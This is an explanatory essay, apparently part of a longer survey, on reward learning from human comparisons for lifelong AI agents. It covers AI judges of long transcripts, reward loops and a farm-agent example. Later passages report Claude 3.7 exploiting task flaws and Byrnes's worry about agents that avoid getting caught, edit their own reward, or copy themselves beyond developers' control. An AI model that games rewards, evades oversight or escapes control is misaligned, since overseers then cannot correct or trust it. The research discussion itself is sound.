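This could direct the rater to the right day in autumn if the agent's estimates are good. An agent that correctly expects the harvest loss calculates a gap of 6.6 between sowing and skipping the cover crop. An agent that expects a loss of 5,000 dollars calculates a gap of only 0.6, so a decision about a broken pump, with a gap of 2, would rank higher. At an expected loss of about 6,200 dollars, the gap is zero and the decision has no importance. The algorithm is therefore likely to leave out decisions whose late effects the agent underestimates, which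 are the ones raters most need to see. A separate model could calculate the importance instead, but it would need a more accurate account of soil than the agent has.

Highlights can also make different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act the same way in the states they both consider important, even if one is much better overall. Because the clips are short, raters still have to predict what happens after each one.

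### AI judges of long transcripts

Developers increasingly have an AI model read the whole record. In *Transect*, Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) note that transcripts of AI agents' work can run to hundreds of pages, more than evaluators can easily follow. But *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that existing tests of AI judges typically use outputs averaging under 500 tokens.

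*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early test on longer records, compared the judgments of 12 AI judges with those of experts on 1,302 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. No judge was right more than 70% of the time when it called an attempt successful. The judges were much worse at noticing unwanted side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for. When the small model GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. It also missed between 24% and 68% of the real side effects, depending on what information it received.

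Newer judges are considerably better at recognizing success. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer on tasks that can take hundreds of steps. People labeled every step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. The researchers then gave the same recordings to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table compares people with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale where 100 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

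| Question about each step | People | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the task is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does it complete that part? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress on that part? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is that part possible at all? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge did nearly as well as people when a result was visible on the screen, but much worse when it had to say whether a step made progress toward the goal. It was also too optimistic, marking only 5.1% of cases as impossible while people marked 15.3%. With less reasoning, it had marked 9.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that questions about progress are more subjective, since people also agreed less about them. But raters of short clips have to judge progress, so an AI judge that replaces them may be weakest at the judgments that matter most for long-term behavior.

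Judges also make more mistakes on longer records. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy on the longest quarter of the records was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower for judging individual steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points lower for finding the first error. Finding the first error matters especially when outcomes come late, because that error may have caused everything that followed.

Results depend heavily on what the judge reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted mistakes into the work of a simulated customer support agent. Four kinds of mistake left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these cases, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because their text was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every mistake of these four kinds and raised no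 false alarms in 100 correct records. The test used short, scripted tasks, so it is weaker evidence of how well a judge would check steps over a year.

A judge's mistakes carry over to agents trained with its rewards. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that used rewards from different AI judges to train agents to operate smartphones. More accurate judges produced better agents.

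People can use AI models as assistants rather than as judges, but Pilditch and Voudouris warn that this makes evaluations hard to reproduce, because two evaluators who ask an assistant different questions may reach different conclusions about the same transcript. Pilditch and Voudouris's software, Transect, places the recorded events and the AI-generated labels on one timeline, so a person can check each label against what the agent did.

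### When helpers share the agent's blind spots

A helper is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Building both from the same model is convenient, and Leike and colleagues consider it an option for their series of agents, but it makes shared mistakes more likely.

An experiment from August 2026 shows how this can happen. Fornasiere and colleagues studied activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines, according to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern.

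The quirks were artificial, and the oracles read internal activity instead of records of behavior. Still, the result suggests that developers should build a helper from a different model than the agent it checks. That protects against the peculiarities of one model but not against errors that many models share. If their training data is wrong about how quickly bare soil loses its fertility, the agent will leave the field bare, and helpers from three different companies may all rate the field as well managed.

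## When the learned reward drives a learner that never stops

In most of the experiments so far, the agent practiced a task many times and then its training ended. A lifelong learner, such as the farm agent or Byrnes's brain-like AGI, has one continuous life and learns from reward throughout it. Raters compare clips during that life, and their choices change what the agent does next and therefore what later clips show. If they make a mistake, there is no restart to clear its effects.

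### Clips from a single life

The Atari agents of 2017 learned in a partly similar way. Games often end when the player fails, so an agent can learn something about the task from seeing a game end. Christiano and colleagues therefore hid deaths and game endings from the agents, which experienced their games as one continuous episode. But the games still restarted in the background, so no mistake had lasting effects.

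When the environment can't be returned to a chosen state, the two clips in a pair usually begin in different situations, which makes the raters' answers harder to interpret. One clip from the farm might come from the second year, when the soil is rich, and the other from the ninth, when it is exhausted. If raters prefer the earlier clip, the reward model learns that rich soil is good, but not in which year the agent worked better. Raters who judge by regret would correct for the different starting points, but the people who judged the delivery van made only about half of that correction.

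### When the fitted reward is already an advantage

Suppose that raters do judge by regret, and so take the long run into account. A developer who doesn't know this may still use the 2017 formula, which assumes that they add up reward. Both assumptions lead to the same kind of equation:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{A} g - \sum_{B} g\right)$$

If raters judge by partial return, g is the reward of each step, but if they judge by regret, it is the step's advantage under the best policy. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so when raters judge by regret, the developer estimates the advantage and calls it a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when an agent trains on that estimate.

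If the estimate is exact, the agent's best behavior doesn't change. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. No sequence of actions can therefore earn more than 0 in total, and an agent earns exactly 0 by always choosing a best action. This makes the highest possible return from every state 0, so the long-term return of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

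The actions with the highest return are the same ones as under the true reward. The discount factor makes no difference because it multiplies zero. The agent also doesn't need to plan, since the action with the highest immediate score is the best one. On the farm, sowing the cover crop scores 0 and skipping it scores −6.6, which already includes the harvest two years later, so an agent that maximized only today's score would still sow.

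In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when its reward was the advantage instead of the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the 2017 formula works so well in practice although it describes human judgment poorly. Their argument also applies to chatbots, which developers often train to maximize the score of the next answer without considering later turns. This is correct if the score is an advantage, but it would be short-sighted if the score were a reward.

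However, advantages can become outdated over an agent's long life. The score of −6.6 for skipping the cover crop depends on how soil behaves, the price of wheat and what the farm can do about poor soil. If a new treatment restores soil cheaply, the score will be wrong, but a reward for good harvests will still be correct. The researchers mention this as a reason to learn a true reward function, which may generalize better when the world changes and would let the agent improve by experiencing long-term outcomes.

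### A loop that pays on every pass

Estimated advantages always contain some error. The error is harmless if the agent picks the action with the highest estimate and that is still the right action. But an agent that treats the estimates as rewards adds them up over time, so small errors can accumulate. They are most dangerous in a loop, a series of steps that ends in the state where it began.

For example, suppose the farm agent can repair a pump or drive a tractor from the barn to the yard and back. If driving has no penalty, the repair can wait, and there is no discounting, then both trips have a true advantage of 0. Suppose the model instead estimates +0.05 for the trip out and −0.02 for the trip back, so each circuit gains 0.03. Finishing the repair also has a true advantage of 0, but suppose the model gives it 50. An agent that picks the highest score finishes the repair, because 50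 is more than 0.05. An agent that adds up future scores never finishes it, because 10,000 circuits total 300, which is more than 50.

Discounting limits how much a loop can earn, but less so for patient agents:

| Discount factor per step | Effective horizon | Value of driving back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 15 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 150 |

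The loop becomes worth more than 50 at an effective horizon of about 3,300 steps, or just under an hour at one step per second. An agent that acts every second and values next year's harvest has a far longer horizon.

The researchers looked for this effect in 90 tiny grid worlds, some with an endpoint worth reaching and others best explored forever. They predicted that an agent trained on the estimated advantages would never finish if any loop had a positive total, and would always finish if every loop had a negative total. Over 1,080 runs, they compared this agent with one that simply picked the highest score. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, so the errors rarely mattered in these worlds. The prediction held in 73 of those runs, and in the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

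One cause is that the comparisons leave the zero point of the scores open, and adding the same amount to every score can turn a loop that loses points into one that gains them. To address this, the researchers pretend that a finished task continues in a final state where nothing happens and every step earns 0. Some clips then run past the end of the task, and comparing them with other clips shows how real steps score relative to doing nothing. In 30 larger grid worlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, especially with many comparisons, but not all the way. Agents that treated the scores as rewards did poorly without these clips, but with them came much closer to the performance of agents that picked the action with the highest score.

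A more direct solution is to subtract the best score in each state from all the scores in that state, so the best is always 0. This removed every difference between the two kinds of agent in the 90 tiny worlds. The researchers still advise against it, because it could change which behavior is best if raters actually judged by partial return. If a developer is sure that raters judged by regret, the subtraction is unnecessary, because the agent can just pick the action with the highest score.

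The researchers warn that even with the extra clips, an arbitrary bias toward finishing or never finishing often remains. They also don't know what determines whether a loop's total reward is positive.

A lifelong learner has no final state, so the remedy doesn't apply. The remedy is also less necessary, because the open zero point doesn't affect which behavior scores best when the learner never stops. But errors that differ from state to state still matter. Without discounting, a lifelong learner scores highest by settling into the routine with the highest average score per step. The tractor's circuit is overrated by 0.015 per step, so it would outscore a routine that is actually better by 0.01 per step.

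### Endless rallies in Pong

If raters were still watching, they would probably object to a tractor that drove back and forth all day. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for one Pong agent at the beginning of training, so raters could not object when it played endless rallies.

The answers came from a program with access to the true score, so human error did not cause the rallies. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing than about winning. This was enough while the agent was still missing the ball. Once it could return every shot, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model gave it no incentive to win. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

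A lifelong learner keeps reaching new situations, so raters need to give it feedback for as long as it runs. The 2017 schedule was based on the assumption that this need would decline, and raters answered about half as many questions per hour after twice as much training. On that schedule, if raters compared 100 pairs a week at the end of the farm's first year, they would compare only 10 a week at the end of the tenth, even if the agent had just bought new machinery or started growing a new crop.

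The farm must also decide how long to keep old comparisons. For the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000, so that new answers would have enough influence. With the same limit and 100 comparisons a week, the farm's raters would replace the whole set every 30 weeks. By the next autumn, the reward model would no longer be training on any comparison from the previous autumn. Keeping every comparison avoids this, but each new answer then has less effect than the one before, which is a problem if the old answers were wrong.

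### When raters change their minds

Raters who approved of bare autumn fields may change their minds after the first failed harvest. Their new comparisons change the reward model, but the agent's value estimates still reflect the old scores. Christiano and colleagues expected the reward to change and chose learning algorithms that could cope with it. For the simulated robots, they also gave the agent an extra incentive to vary its actions, so that it would keep exploring when the reward changed.

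An agent that never restarts can keep outdated values for a long time. Suppose it values a bare autumn field at +10, and the new verdicts imply a value of −5. If it updates this value once every autumn by temporal-difference learning, and each update closes 10% of the remaining gap, the value doesn't turn negative until the eleventh autumn.

The agent can avoid most of this delay by storing its observations, rescoring them with the new reward model and learning from them repeatedly. It could then correct its estimate of a bare field's value overnight. But it can only rescore what it has observed, so if the old scores kept it from ever sowing a cover crop, it has no data on what a cover crop does. Rescoring also doesn't undo any damage already done to the soil.

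### Acts that nobody can take back

Byrnes thinks that new situations are a smaller problem for an agent that never stops learning than for one that does. *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes between a reward function that rewards the wrong things and a value function that misjudges unfamiliar situations. An agent uses its value function to choose between plans, and innovative plans lead to unfamiliar situations. Any misjudgment remains if training has ended, but if the agent is still learning, the reward function corrects the value as soon as the agent carries out the plan, and the situation is no longer unfamiliar.

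Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is irreversible acts, where correction comes too late. His examples are an AI that permanently edits its own reward function or creates a new AGI. The second is anything the agent deliberately avoids, as when people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They never find out how rewarding it would have been, so experience never corrects their judgment. Avoiding the drug is sensible, but avoidance can also preserve a mistake. A farm agent that wrongly considers cover crops a waste of money will never sow one, so it won't discover its error.

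This argument relies on the reward function giving the correct reward as soon as something happens. A reward model fitted to raters' choices may misjudge events unlike those it was trained on, and the agent's value function then quickly learns the mistake. New comparisons can correct the reward model only if a clip shows the new behavior. At the rate used in the Atari experiments, any given moment of the agent's life has roughly a 1 in 180 chance of appearing in a clip, and an irreversible act may well happen only once.

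Delayed harm is also difficult to handle. The farm agent can become familiar with a new pesticide in a day, but if the harm takes two years to appear, the agent may have treated every field many times before anyone sees it. The accumulated damage may be permanent even though each treatment was easy to stop at the time. An agent can therefore reach Byrnes's first exception without doing anything dramatic, if its effects are slow enough.

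Irreversible acts therefore need to be judged before they happen. Raters could evaluate imagined behavior, as in ReQueST, or an overseer could approve each step, as in MONA. Both approaches depend on foresight, so they fail if nobody suspects that the act is irreversible. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting how widely the agent may use a new method until its delayed effects are known. For example, the agent could try the pesticide on one field for two years.

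### A judge for an agent that plans

Byrnes has doubts about using a learned judge as the reward function of a brain-like AGI because such an AGI would learn differently from language models, which acquire most of their behavior by imitating human text. Training on human preferences then selects among behaviors the model already has, and developers limit how far it moves from them. If this training goes too far, the model finds useless but harmless outputs that score highly and make no sense, such as the same word over and over.

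A brain-like AGI would learn everything it does from reward, with no imitated behavior to start from. The optimization would therefore have to be strong, and by assumption the system would be good at making and carrying out long-term plans. If its reward model contained a mistake, the system would competently pursue the wrong goal. Byrnes adds that a reward based on what a judge observes is the same whether the system avoids bad behavior or only avoids getting caught.

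One reader answered in the comments that a judge could be as smart as the agent. Reward models for language models are often language models themselves, and evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Spam filters, for instance, are hard to fool. Byrnes replied that this wouldn't work for an agent that makes foresighted plans. To keep up with it, the judge would also need to plan and reason about what to do next, but toward good ends. Such a judge would be an AGI with good goals, which nobody knows how to build.

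On the farm, the agent might buy three neighbors' water rights. A clip would show an ordinary purchase. Judging whether it is good for the valley takes far more skill than recognizing a failed harvest, because the judge has to work out what the agent could do with the water over the next ten years, how the neighbors could respond and which results would be acceptable.

The argument is strongest if the agent hides its plan, because the judge then has to reconstruct it. If the agent has to write the plan down and follow it, checking the plan may be easier than inventing it. It is also unclear whether a judge that predicts the results of plans and scores them must have goals of its own, and Byrnes presented this step tentatively. But the models' weak results on *TASTE* give little reason to assume that good judges of plans will be easy to build.

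### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters on *Foom & Doom 2* were more optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that training on human feedback and other current safety methods would transfer straightforwardly to the kind of AI Byrnes describes. He also thinks developers would probably reach it gradually, by using language models as components. No experiment can settle the disagreement directly, because this kind of AI doesn't exist yet. Byrnes says his concerns would apply to language models too if reward came to determine much more of their behavior and they kept learning without limit.

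Another reply is that developers can keep correcting the reward as problems appear. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had exploited flaws in its tasks and that, after the company worked on the problem, Claude 4 did so much less. Byrnes agrees that ordinary methods should fix such obvious misbehavior, but he worries about an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do something drastic, such as copying itself to computers outside its developers' control. Raters can't penalize that before it happens, and afterward it may be too late. Byrnes recommends creating fake opportunities to check whether the agent takes them, but he doesn't consider this a sufficient plan. New comparisons therefore work best for mistakes that are visible and reversible, like the rallies in Pong.

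Others suggested using a language model as the judge and giving it written principles. Such a judge could take into account what people meant as well as what they wrote. Byrnes thinks his objection to learned judges also applies here. One commenter noted that in people, the brainstem seems to supervise a much smarter cortex. Byrnes replied that this supervision is imperfect. For example, the brainstem makes people want to eat under certain conditions, but people have invented drugs such as Ozempic that suppress the desire.

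Weaker but trustworthy AI systems could also help judge a stronger one, as in recursive reward modeling. Byrnes objects that nobody yet has a trustworthy brain-like AGI, even a weak one. He also doubts that a helper could check a small sample of a lifelong learner's decisions. His example is an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organization of a new company. Each decision builds on what the AI learned in those months, so a helper that looks at one output in isolation can't tell whether it is good. Checking 0.1% of the decisions would take almost as much work as redoing the whole project.

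That objection is probably too pessimistic for some kinds of work. An auditor can check a company's accounts without having run the company, because the receipts and contracts are on record. A helper could likewise check the farm's water use against the meter readings. But the objection is strong for decisions that depend on judgment built up over years, and a clip from the agent's ninth year shows almost none of that background.

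Developers would not have to rely on clips if they could read the agent's internal activity directly, but *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* points out that a system's internals keep changing as long as it keeps learning. Developers might have to pause the system repeatedly to reanalyze it, and they could lose out to a competitor who let a similar system run uninterrupted.

A helper could instead accompany the agent from the beginning and learn whatever it learns, which would give it the background to understand a decision in the ninth year. According to Byrnes, this creates a new risk, because the helper has to adopt the same new ideas and options that may have changed the agent's goals. After nine years, both systems would no longer resemble the versions the developers tested.
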